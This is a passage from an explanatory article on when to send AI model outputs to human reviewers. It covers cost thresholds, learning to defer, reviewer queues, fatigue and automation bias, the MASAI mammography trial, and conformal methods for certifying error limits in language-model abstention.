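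As the cost of an error, L, rises, c/L approaches zero and the threshold approaches 1 − a, the reviewer's error rate. The reviewer's accuracy then matters far more than the fee. If an error costs 1,000, it is worth paying a specialist who errs 2% of the time up to 30 more per case than a generalist who errs 5% of the time.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Telling a patient that a dangerous pair of drugs is safe does more harm than warning about a harmless pair. Let p be the model's probability that the pair is dangerous. The expected costs are:

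- Call the pair safe: p × (cost of a miss)
- Warn the patient: (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)
- Review: c + (1 − a) × [p × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)]

The third line assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to err on dangerous and harmless pairs. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, use the same expression for review, with a miss costing 100, a false alarm 3 and a review 1. At those prices, the cheapest action depends on p as follows:

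| Reviewer's accuracy | Call it safe | Review | Warn without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Below 1.0% | 1.0% to 67% | Above 67% |
| 95% | Below 1.2% | 1.2% to 24% | Above 24% |
| 90% | Below 1.4% | 1.4% to 13% | Above 13% |
| 70% | Below 2.7% | 2.7% to 3.4% | Above 3.4% |

As with the fallible pharmacist in the previous section, the reviewer's mistakes mainly move one limit, in this case the upper one. Reviewing a warning can prevent at most a false alarm, worth 3, but risks a miss, worth 100. An operator with a 90% accurate pharmacist should therefore issue most warnings without the pharmacist's confirmation.

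### The cases that reach the reviewer

Yu and colleagues prove that sending a set of cases to a reviewer raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on those cases. A reviewer's average accuracy can be a poor guide to their accuracy on the cases they are sent.

Suppose a model would answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, including 60 of the 100 it is least sure of, and those 100 go to a pharmacist instead. If the pharmacist is right 95% of the time on ordinary questions and does as well on these, review adds 35 right answers. But if the model is unsure because the questions concern obscure drugs, the pharmacist may know little about them either. If the pharmacist gets 55 right, the total falls to 895 and the operator has paid for 100 reviews.

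An operator has to measure the reviewer's accuracy on the kind of cases the policy sends them. Ideally, the operator checks a sample of the reviewer's decisions against a better source, such as a specialist panel or the eventual outcome.

### Learning to defer

Deferring cases to a person works best when the person and the model find different questions hard, and can do little when they struggle with the same ones. Methods that exploit this difference are called *learning to defer*, a term from *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017). Earlier methods gave the system a fixed penalty for each case it declined. *Predict Responsibly* replaced that penalty with the loss from the decision the person would make, and showed that the older approach is the special case in which the person does equally well on every case.

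For example, a model that detects melanoma may be unreliable on the rare kind without pigment. A rule based only on the model's confidence would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even less reliable on them, the model should decide despite its low confidence. Similarly, if the doctor's decisions are biased against one group of patients, a less biased model should defer to the doctor less often for that group.

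For example, a pharmacy might receive equal numbers of two kinds of question and have time to review half of them.

| | New cancer drugs | Children's doses |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 70% | 85% |
| Pharmacist right | 60% | 98% |

Without review, 77.5% of the answers are right. The model is less confident about cancer drugs, so a confidence rule sends those questions to the pharmacist, and accuracy falls to 72.5%. Sending the pharmacist the questions about children's doses instead raises accuracy to 84%.

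Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the best rule when all errors cost the same and review is free: defer if the person's probability of being right is at least as high as that of the model's best answer. To learn this rule, they treat "defer" as one more label that a classifier can choose. For each training case, the loss is

−log P(right label) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log P(defer)

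The classifier can reduce its loss by giving more probability to the right label and, if the expert was right, also to deferring. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss leads to the best rule.

An operator could instead estimate the model's accuracy and the expert's separately and compare them. Mozannar and Sontag object that this prevents the model from specialising. In their example, the model can separate classes only with a straight line, but the larger of two groups of cases needs a more complicated boundary. The expert classifies that larger group perfectly. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably fits neither. If training takes the expert into account, the model can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well. They expect this benefit to be greatest when data or model capacity is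 limited, so the argument is weaker for large models.

Specialisation also makes the model depend on the expert. If reviewers are absent, the model has to decide cases it learned to leave to them. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) argue against joint training for this reason in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. Separate estimates are in any case the practical option for an operator who rents a language model and can't retrain it. A table like the one above, filled in from past cases, would be a reasonable start.

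### A richer risk estimate that cost more

Yu and colleagues found a case where better estimates of a model's error risk did not lead to better deferral. Their model used weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River in the north-western United States would be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They trained it on data from before 2011 and tested it on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards.

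The EcoTrust method estimates the chance of error from six groups of signals, including entropy, disagreement among several models and distance from the training data. It ranked errors slightly better than confidence alone (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869). A simulated, perfect reviewer handled the deferred days.

| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, warning above 50% | 0% | About 2.6 |
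| Model alone, cut-off adjusted to the costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| EcoTrust | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| Confidence rule | 31.0% | 0.416 |

A review costs 1, so EcoTrust spent 0.440 a day on reviews and lost 0.127 to errors. The confidence rule did better on both, spending 0.310 and losing 0.106.

The likely reason is the very low threshold. When a miss counts 100 times as much as a review, EcoTrust has to distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk on days the model predicts are safe. It had 1,195 days to learn from, with only about 98 errors. Most of the pairs that AUROC compares don't involve risks near 1%.

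In the second row of the table, with no reviewer, adjusting the model's cut-off to the costs removed about three-quarters of the cost. EcoTrust reduced the cost by only another 0.029 a day, although it had a perfect reviewer on nearly half the days. An operator should adjust the cut-off before paying anyone to review.

The result also depends on the underlying model. Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 other models, and EcoTrust beat the plain confidence rule on six. They then trained a simpler method on the same data, using only the model's confidence and predicted label. It also beat the plain rule on six, and its average cost was 0.008 a day lower than EcoTrust's, a difference that could be due to chance. So most of EcoTrust's benefit on those six models probably came from correcting badly calibrated confidence rather than from the extra signals.

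Imperfect reviewers could make the results worse. The model was already right on 93.05% of the days that EcoTrust sent to review, slightly above its overall 92.7%, because the high cost of a miss led EcoTrust to send many predictions of safety that were probably right. Simulated reviewers who were 90% accurate therefore lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, while those who were 95% accurate raised it to 93.6%. With reviewers who were 70% accurate, the cost was 1.563 a day even when the rule took their accuracy into account, far more than with the adjusted cut-off alone.

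Yu and colleagues also applied the Columbia River model to ten other river stations without retraining it, and its error rate rose to between 34% and 83%. EcoTrust has a safeguard that raises the estimated risk to at least 50% when a day's data look unlike the training data. The safeguard was triggered on every day at all ten stations, so every day went to review, at a cost of 1 each. Assuming that review is unlimited and always correct, sending every day to review had the lowest cost at eight stations. The plain confidence rule sent between 8% and 36% of days to review and did not have the lowest cost at any station.

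The safeguard correctly detected that the model was facing conditions it could not handle well, but it could not identify which days most needed human review. With the review rate fixed at half of all days and reviewer accuracy set to 95%, the daily cost was 1.773 under EcoTrust and 1.778 under the confidence rule, compared with 1.865 without review.

The result from one river classifier disproves the claim that better error ranking always lowers cost, but it doesn't show that plain confidence is the best guide for language models. The classifier had two possible answers and usable probabilities, whereas a language model may offer only a stated confidence that is far too high. A language model's answer can also be partly right, and a reviewer can rewrite it instead of choosing between two labels. Measuring how much an input differs from the training data is easy for temperature and rainfall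 but much harder for a patient's question. The river task was also unusually simple, since a model that used only the month was right 94.1% of the time, more often than the model Yu and colleagues used.

### Choosing cases when reviewers are scarce

So far, every case that met the threshold went to review. If a pharmacist can take only k cases a day, the operator should rank them by expected saving, which with equal error costs is

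rL − c − (1 − a)L

and send the k highest, stopping early if the savings turn negative. This can produce a very different order from ranking by doubt. Suppose a review costs 6 and the pharmacist is 95% accurate:

| Question | Chance the model is wrong | Error cost | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cream for a mild rash | 40% | 10 | −2.5 |
| Whether to take a tablet with food | 20% | 100 | 9 |
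| Whether to add fluconazole to warfarin | 10% | 500 | 19 |

The warfarin question should go to the pharmacist first, even though the model is least doubtful about it, and the rash should not go at all. Because the cases where review saves the most go first, each additional review saves no more than the one before. Yu and colleagues prove this in general. If some reviews take longer than others, the operator should compare savings per minute.

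### Queues

Every minute a pharmacist spends reviewing one question delays the questions behind it, and the pharmacist's fee doesn't account for that delay. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) work out the consequences in *Queue & AI*, using equations and illustrative numbers but no data from a real workplace.

When cases arrive at random, the average wait is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × m

where ρ is the share of time that the reviewers are busy, m is the average time a case takes and v measures how much that time varies. The first factor is 1 when reviewers are busy half the time and 9 when they are busy 90% of the time. Small increases in workload can therefore cause long delays in a team that is already stretched.

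Bartolucci and Vivo assume that a reviewer first glances at a draft and estimates its chance of containing an error. A careful check is worthwhile if that chance exceeds

θ/(κK)

where θ is the cost that an hour of review imposes on the rest of the queue, K is the loss from an error that escapes, and κ is the reviewer's skill, meaning how quickly checking reduces the risk. In one calculation, risky drafts become more common while the arrival rate stays the same. Reviewers spend longer on checks and corrections, so θ rises from 0.43 to 1.32 and the threshold rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. Reviewers are busy only 62% of the time in the second case, up from 50%, but they now wave through drafts with a 30% chance of error.

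With a fixed team, raising the threshold for human review is efficient. It is still alarming, because reviewers examine fewer of the moderately risky drafts when risky drafts are most common. An operator who sees the threshold rising can add reviewers or have the system abstain more often, though the model doesn't include these options.

Errors missed in review also create more work later. In another of their examples, doing a task by hand takes about an hour. With AI, a person spends half an hour reviewing the draft, but 15% of drafts later come back for lengthy correction. This lowers the average time per task to 0.85 hours but makes it vary much more. If an average of 0.5 tasks arrive per hour, the formula gives a wait of 0.55 hours for manual work and 0.71 hours with AI. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because a busy team gains more from the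 lower average than it loses from the variation.

### Dividing cases among several reviewers

With several reviewers, the operator must also decide who gets which case. Suppose that two reviewers each have time for one case:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| First case | 95% | 90% |
| Second case | 94% | 60% |

If the first case goes to the reviewer most likely to get it right, the second goes to B, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55 out of two. Swapping the reviewers raises it to 1.84. Alves and colleagues propose a method, DeCCaF, that assigns a whole batch of cases at once. One model estimates the classifier's chance of being right on each case, another estimates each reviewer's, and a solver finds the assignment with the most expected correct decisions within everyone's workload limit. The limits can change daily without retraining, and the method needs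 only one reviewer's decision for each past case.

The DeCCaF study tested the method on applications to open bank accounts, where missing a fraud costs more than rejecting an honest customer. Both the applications and the nine fraud analysts were synthetic. DeCCaF lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and beat another learning-to-defer method in five of six scenarios, with no clear winner in the sixth. In one typical scenario, the cost per 100 cases was 3.4, compared with 3.63 for the other method and 4.0 for random assignment. In the sixth, it was 0.79, compared with 0.80 for random assignment. The estimates of which analyst would be right ranked cases worse than chance in that scenario, so they were little help in assigning cases.

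Alves and colleagues also warn that such a system may give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose error rate then looks worse than a weaker colleague's. An employer who judged analysts by error rate would then penalise the most skilled. Alves and colleagues propose giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which keeps the comparison fair and shows whether anyone's accuracy has changed.

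### Fatigue

A reviewer's accuracy also changes during a shift. If the reviewer in the opening example falls from 95% to 90% accuracy, the threshold rises from 6% to 11%, and a policy that keeps the 6% threshold will send the reviewer cases late in the shift that the model would have handled better.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALCON, a method that counts the cases a reviewer has already taken. Each case sent to the reviewer affects how reliable they will be on later ones. FALCON learns by trial and error when to defer to the reviewer, subject to limits on the total number of deferrals.

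Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on real images but simulated all the reviewers, whose accuracy rose briefly and then fell along an S-shaped curve. They averaged accuracy over every level of coverage. On images of everyday objects, FALCON beat the best rival by 2.4 percentage points when reviewers barely tired, 4.6 with normal fatigue and 4.2 with rapid fatigue. On the three other sets of images, its lead was between 0.9 and 1.5 points.

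One test took its fatigue curve from a 1997 study, in which the share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammograms. FALCON again outperformed the competing methods when the simulated reviewers followed that curve. The real data makes the size of the decline more believable, but the simulation still assumed that every case tired the reviewers equally, that their mistakes didn't depend on how hard an image was, and that they didn't recover until the next session. The experiment therefore can't show whether a ten-minute break would help more than a better policy.

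### How people respond to a model's answer

Reviewers usually see the model's draft, and the calculations above don't account for this. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, makes a reviewer's overall accuracy misleading.

Consider a reviewer who approves everything. If the model is right 95% of the time, so is the reviewer, and the simple rule would set a threshold of 6%. Yet the review changes nothing and is not worth any price. The operator needs two figures instead: d, the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects, and s, the share of right drafts that the reviewer spoils. The case should go to review when

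r > (c/L + s)/(d + s)

With d at 95% and s at 5%, the threshold is 6%, as before. A reviewer influenced by the draft might correct only 40% of the wrong drafts and spoil 1% of the right ones. The threshold is then almost the same, about 5%, but on drafts with a 20% chance of error, this reviewer reduces that chance by only about 7 percentage points, compared with 15 for the independent reviewer.

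Experiments on clinicians suggest that the concern is justified. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors working with AI. Clinicians' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, and wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez says this evidence comes from single or design-limited studies, which are too weak to establish how large or lasting the effect is. An experiment may also exaggerate the effect if it includes far more AI errors than a clinic would see, or understate it if participants know they are being tested.

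People can also make too little use of good advice, so giving them the final say can remove most of a model's advantage. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, physicians with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The cases were written descriptions, so the gap may not carry over to real patients.

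Relying on AI may gradually weaken reviewers too. One study looked at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become bowel cancer, in 28.4% of them before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so something else that changed between them may have caused the drop. If AI was the cause, a reviewer's accuracy measured when a system is introduced will overstate their accuracy later.

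Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the model's draft. Sánchez favours forming hypotheses first and treating the system's output as one piece of evidence, but presents this as a concept rather than a tested remedy. Recording a judgement first also makes each review longer and more expensive.

### Deferral in medical imaging

CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, uses learning to defer in medical imaging. It leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and uses past cases with known outcomes to learn which of the AI's scores indicate that a clinician would be more reliable. New cases with those scores go to a clinician, and the AI decides the rest. The researchers tested it on past patients' records, using opinions that clinicians had already given. Such a test can show that clinicians and the AI err on different images, but not how clinicians would behave if they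 received only the deferred cases or knew that the AI had been unsure.

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a policy on patients as they arrived. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. After 19 exclusions, the AI-supported group had 53,043 women and the standard group had 52,872 (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

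In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial tested how much human attention each case should get, not whether some cases needed none.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
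| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Interval cancers* are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They include the cancers that screening missed. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. Reading work fell by 44%. If the trial counted work in readings, that means slightly more than one reading per woman instead of two.

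Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group, 82 compared with 93. The difference is too small to establish a reduction. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and their result only just does so. This is good evidence that AI-guided reading was not much worse on this measure, but much weaker evidence that it was better. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), but these were descriptive comparisons of small numbers.

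The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because the AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared at a later screening, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those would be a downside of the policy. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither this kind of overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

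MASAI is much stronger evidence for reducing reviewers' work than any simulation, because real radiologists worked under the policy and the researchers followed the women for two years. The trial can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images, because the AI group had both. The radiologists also knew which mammograms they were reading with AI, so the results already include any automation bias.

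MASAI's findings apply to one version of the software, with one cut-off. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of past screenings in Norway, compared that version with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. With either version, more than half of the women who later had an interval cancer would have had only one radiologist read their mammogram under MASAI's rule.

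## Setting thresholds from error costs or error limits

An operator can set a checking policy by assigning a cost to errors and minimising the total cost, as in most of the examples so far. Alternatively, the operator can cap the error rate among the answers the system gives on its own, and let it answer as many cases as the cap allows. Choosing an error cost also determines an error rate, and a cap implies some cost for errors.

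If a perfect reviewer charges $5 a case, reviewing cases with a 2% chance of error averts 0.02 errors per case on average, at a cost of $5/0.02 = $250 per averted error. An operator who sets the review threshold at 2% therefore values an averted error at $250, even if nobody chose that figure. If the reviewer errs on 1% of cases, the same review averts only 0.01 errors on average, and the implied value doubles to $500.

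Working back from a cap to a price requires knowing how risk varies between cases. This table divides 1,000 invented cases by their chance of error:

| Chance of error | Cases | Error rate if the system answers this row and those above | Cost per error averted by reviewing this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500 | 0.2% | $2,500 |
| 1% | 200 | 0.43% | $500 |
| 2% | 100 | 0.63% | $250 |
| 5% | 100 | 1.1% | $100 |
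| 20% | 100 | 3.0% | $25 |

If the operator prices each error at $250, it answers the 800 cases in the first three rows and gets 0.63% of them wrong. If it instead caps the error rate among its answers at 1%, it can also answer 75 of the next 100 cases, which brings the total to 8.75 expected errors in 875 answers, or exactly 1%. The riskiest cases it answers have a 5% chance of error, so the cap implies that avoiding an error is worth only $100. The cap is much looser than a rule that defers every case with more than a 1% chance of error, because the easy cases pull the average down.

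The two policies also react differently to a change in the mix of cases. If 500 more of the easiest cases arrive, an operator with a fixed price treats every case as before. An operator with a 1% cap can now answer every case in the 5% row and about 16 cases with a 20% chance of error. This lowers the implied value of an averted error to $25, although errors do as much harm as before.

Comparing two systems also requires weighing wrong answers against abstentions, as the ranking of Gemini and Claude models in the first section showed. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that common scores do this implicitly. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as an error, while the share of all questions answered wrongly counts it as a success.

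Prices and limits change, so the operator needs an adjustable threshold. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model to abstain left its coverage, the share of questions it answers, largely fixed. Retraining one such model with different rewards for abstaining barely changed its coverage. They instead trained a model only for accuracy and applied a separate confidence threshold to its answers. At the same coverage, this approach had an average error rate 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than three methods that train the model to abstain.

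### Who sets the price

A system's provider usually pays for checks, but users may bear the cost of its errors. Suppose an error costs a user $250 and costs the provider $20 in refunds and lost business. The provider's threshold is then $5/$20 = 25%, so it reviews nothing in the table. Reviewing the last two rows would cost $1,000 and prevent 25 errors, which would save users $6,250.

A court or regulator can narrow this gap by making the provider pay for the harm, or a customer can write an error limit into the contract. An outsider can enforce a limit more easily, because they can test it on labelled cases without knowing the provider's costs. But a provider can meet a limit by declining difficult cases, which also hurts users.

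A stricter remedy is mandatory review, in which a person examines every case regardless of the model's confidence. The main argument for it is that no one reviews the model's confident mistakes under a policy based on confidence. Mandatory review also removes the provider's temptation to choose a convenient threshold and leaves a person answerable for each decision.

The usual objection to mandatory review is that it wastes reviewers' limited time. In the table, the 500 safest cases would take half of that time and contain one expected error, while the 100 riskiest contain 20. If reviewers have time for 200 careful reviews, examining all 1,000 cases would leave them a fifth as long for each. They could also add errors to the safest cases, as the previous section explained.

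The reply is convincing only if the risk estimates are sound. A new service has little evidence that its safest cases have a 0.2% chance of error, and it can collect that evidence by reviewing every case for a while. Mandatory review can also make sense permanently where an error could kill someone and there are enough good reviewers. Even the cases in the first row of the table would then be worth reviewing, at $2,500 for each averted error.

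### Asking professionals for a threshold

Doctors also have to weigh errors against unnecessary precautions, and *decision-curve analysis* lets them express the trade-off without valuing each separately. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. At exactly 20%, he is indifferent between having the biopsy and skipping it, even though the biopsy is four times as likely to be unnecessary as to prevent a missed cancer. He therefore considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. In general, a threshold of p implies a harm ratio of (1 − p)/p.

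The method then scores a policy by its *net benefit*:

true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p/(1 − p)

For a checking policy, a true positive is a wrong draft sent to review, and a false positive is a correct draft sent to review. At a threshold of 2%, reviewing the cases in the last two rows of the earlier table catches 25 wrong drafts and sends 175 correct ones to review, for a net benefit of 0.021. This is equivalent to catching 21 wrong drafts per 1,000 cases with no unnecessary reviews. Reviewing everything has a net benefit of 0.010, and reviewing nothing has 0.

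Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the threshold axis "preference" and comparing policies across a range of thresholds. If the same policy performs best throughout the plausible range, an operator can choose it without deciding exactly how much worse one error is than the other. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* compares policies this way for sending cell samples to an expert. Its main range runs from 5%, where a missed cancer counts 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral, to 30%, where it counts about 2.3 times as much. On 569 samples, the model did better than both referring everyone and referring no one over most of that range.

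Finding the plausible range is harder than doing the arithmetic. In *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?*, Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked for the blood clot risk at which a hospital patient should receive a preventive drug that can cause bleeding. They surveyed 214 physicians and applied each candidate threshold to the records of 41,036 patients.

| Source of the threshold | Threshold | Patients above it |
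|---|---|---|
| Decision analysis, health effects only | 0.3% | 75.4% |
| Decision analysis, counting costs | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| Best sum of sensitivity and specificity | 0.52% | 30.6% |
| Cut-off of an existing points score | 0.52% | 30.6% |
| Physicians' stated threshold | 5% | Under 0.5% |
| Physicians' actual prescribing | 0.55% | 29.2% |

The physicians' stated threshold was about nine times the one their prescribing implied. The survey also asked how many patients they would treat to prevent one clot. The median answer was 50, and since the drug prevents about 37% of clots, this implies a threshold of 1/(50 × 0.37) = 5.4%. This agrees with the median stated threshold, but individual physicians' answers to the two questions were uncorrelated (r = −0.05), so neither question seems to measure a stable preference.

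Mittman and colleagues favour a threshold of about 0.5% because three of the approaches converge there, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. For a well-calibrated model, the threshold with the best sum of sensitivity and specificity is the average risk, which does not take harm into account. The prescribing figure comes from physicians using software that labelled patients "high-risk" at 0.75%, and the label probably influenced them. The first two rows are more useful for deciding who should set the threshold. Counting costs at $100,000 per year of healthy life raised the threshold from 0.3% to 1.0%, so a patient who pays nothing and a hospital on a budget could reasonably disagree about most of the patients.

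Observing people's decisions is probably a better way to set a threshold than asking them for a number. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* (Boland and Lehmann, 2010) inferred thresholds from physicians' treatment recommendations, because physicians are poor at estimating the probabilities needed to state a threshold directly. An operator could similarly show pharmacists past cases with known outcomes and ask which ones they would have wanted to review. But this reveals the pharmacists' preferences, which may differ from those of patients.

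### Certifying an error limit

An operator who has chosen an error limit still has to show that the system meets it. If the true error rate among accepted cases were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n randomly chosen accepted cases would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So an operator who finds no errors in 299 such cases can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If the system accepts half of its cases, the operator needs about 598 labelled cases to get 299 accepted ones.

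Each error raises the number of accepted cases the operator needs, to 473 with one error and 628 with two. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. Stricter limits require far more cases, and certifying the 0.2% in the first row of the earlier table would take 1,497 without an error.

Setting a reliable threshold also requires accurate labels. When Salem and colleagues randomly reversed 5% of the labels used to set a threshold, one model's coverage fell from 84.9% to 56.6%. With 10% reversed, it fell to 8.5%. Random labeling mistakes make the system too cautious, because most accepted answers are right and a reversed label usually turns a right answer into an apparent error. If a grader regularly passed a certain kind of wrong answer, the certified threshold would instead let through too many wrong answers.

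### Why trying many thresholds weakens the claim

The 299-case calculation applies to one threshold, chosen in advance. An operator who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes has 20 chances to accept an unsafe threshold. If all 20 were unsafe and the tests were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. In practice the thresholds are tested on mostly the same cases, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

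Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, correct for this by treating each threshold as a separate hypothesis. For each one, the operator assumes that the error rate is above the limit α and calculates how surprising the labelled cases would then be. The operator also chooses δ, the acceptable chance of certifying any unsafe threshold, and can keep within it in two ways:

- The *Bonferroni correction* divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds and a δ of 5%, each has to pass at 0.25%, which takes 597 accepted cases without an error instead of 299.
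- *Fixed-sequence testing* puts the thresholds in order before looking at the labels, usually from strictest to loosest. It tests each at the full 5% and stops at the first failure.

Fixed-sequence testing doesn't need to divide the 5% among the thresholds, because the operator can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the sequence starts at a very strict threshold, however, that threshold may accept only ten cases, which are too few to certify it, and the test would stop immediately. With either correction, the error rate at the chosen threshold is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ.

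*Conformal risk control* offers a different kind of guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, add to the n labelled cases an imaginary one with the worst possible loss, B. They then choose the loosest threshold at which

(total loss on the labelled cases + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 labelled cases, a 1% limit and a loss of 1 for each wrong answer, the operator can accept up to nine wrong answers among those cases. The expected loss on the next case is then at most 1% if the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that the next case could equally well have been any of the labelled ones.

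This is an average over all the sets of labelled cases the operator might have drawn. A procedure could average 1% by producing a threshold with a 0.5% error rate nine times in ten and one with a 5.5% error rate one time in ten. An operator who calibrates once and then deploys would usually prefer the high-probability guarantee.

The method also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold tightens. The share of all cases that get wrong answers meets this condition, but it can be misleading. If a system answers 100 of 1,000 cases and gets ten wrong, the share is 1%, yet 10% of its answers are wrong. The error rate among the answers can rise as the threshold tightens, and the original method can then fail badly. In the first section, for example, this rate rose when raising the threshold from 60% to 70% removed a right answer.

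Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the guarantee to such cases by adding an allowance for instability. For selective prediction, the allowance is

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n + 1)

where K is the largest number of places in the confidence ranking that the threshold moves when the operator removes one labelled case. If K averages 5, then with 999 cases and a 1% limit the allowance is about one percentage point, as large as the limit itself. A signal that ranks answers well keeps K small. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) takes another route and proves that, for a finite list of thresholds, the excess over the limit grows only with the logarithm of the list's length and shrinks as the operator labels more cases.

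### Three methods tested on language models

Three methods from 2026 apply these ideas to language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proposes confidence-interval calibration (CIC). HG-CRC, from Salem and colleagues, sets thresholds for groups of cases. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents SC-LEC. All three methods abstain on every case if no threshold passes.

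| Method | Stated guarantee | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| CIC | The error rate among answers is at most α, with probability 1 − δ | All answers together |
| HG-CRC | The error rate is at most α for every group at once, with probability 1 − δ | The cases that each group's own threshold accepts |
| SC-LEC | The error rate among answers is at most α on average; 1 − δ applies only to certifying a safe starting threshold | All answers together |

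CIC calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold and picks the loosest threshold whose bound is within the limit. Dong and Shinnou tried two bounds. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the exact calculation that gives the figure of 299. The Hoeffding bound is simpler but much looser, so it would require 14,979 accepted cases without an error.

They tested seven models on two sets of questions, using semantic entropy from ten samples as the confidence signal, and repeated each test on 100 random splits of the data. These are some results for TriviaQA with a 5% limit and the Clopper–Pearson bound:

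| Model | Splits with no certified threshold | Coverage in the other splits | Error rate in the other splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 71.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 62.1% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 39.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34 | 23.8% | 3.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 99 | 29.9% | 5.7% |

With the Hoeffding bound, six of the seven models had no certified threshold in any split. The last row of the table shows a limit of all such guarantees. They restrict how often the procedure certifies an unsafe threshold, and certifying no threshold always counts as a success. When a model rarely passes, the passes it does get may well be due to luck. On the other set of questions, Vicuna-13B passed in only 14 splits, and its error rate in those averaged 5.5%.

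CIC's proof also covers a stricter procedure than the one used in the experiments. It assumes a list of thresholds fixed in advance, each tested at δ divided by the length of the list. The experiments tested each threshold at the full δ. Dong and Shinnou justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which requires stopping at the first failure, but their printed algorithm continues after one. Most error rates still stayed below the limit, which is encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't apply to these results.

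SC-LEC addresses the instability problem. An earlier method, LEC, accepted the loosest threshold that met the limit on the labelled cases, with a small correction. Wang and colleagues built an example with 25 labelled cases and a 20% limit in which LEC's true error rate averages 20.8%. They also note that an allowance like the one above must be divided by coverage, so it doubles for a system that answers half its cases.

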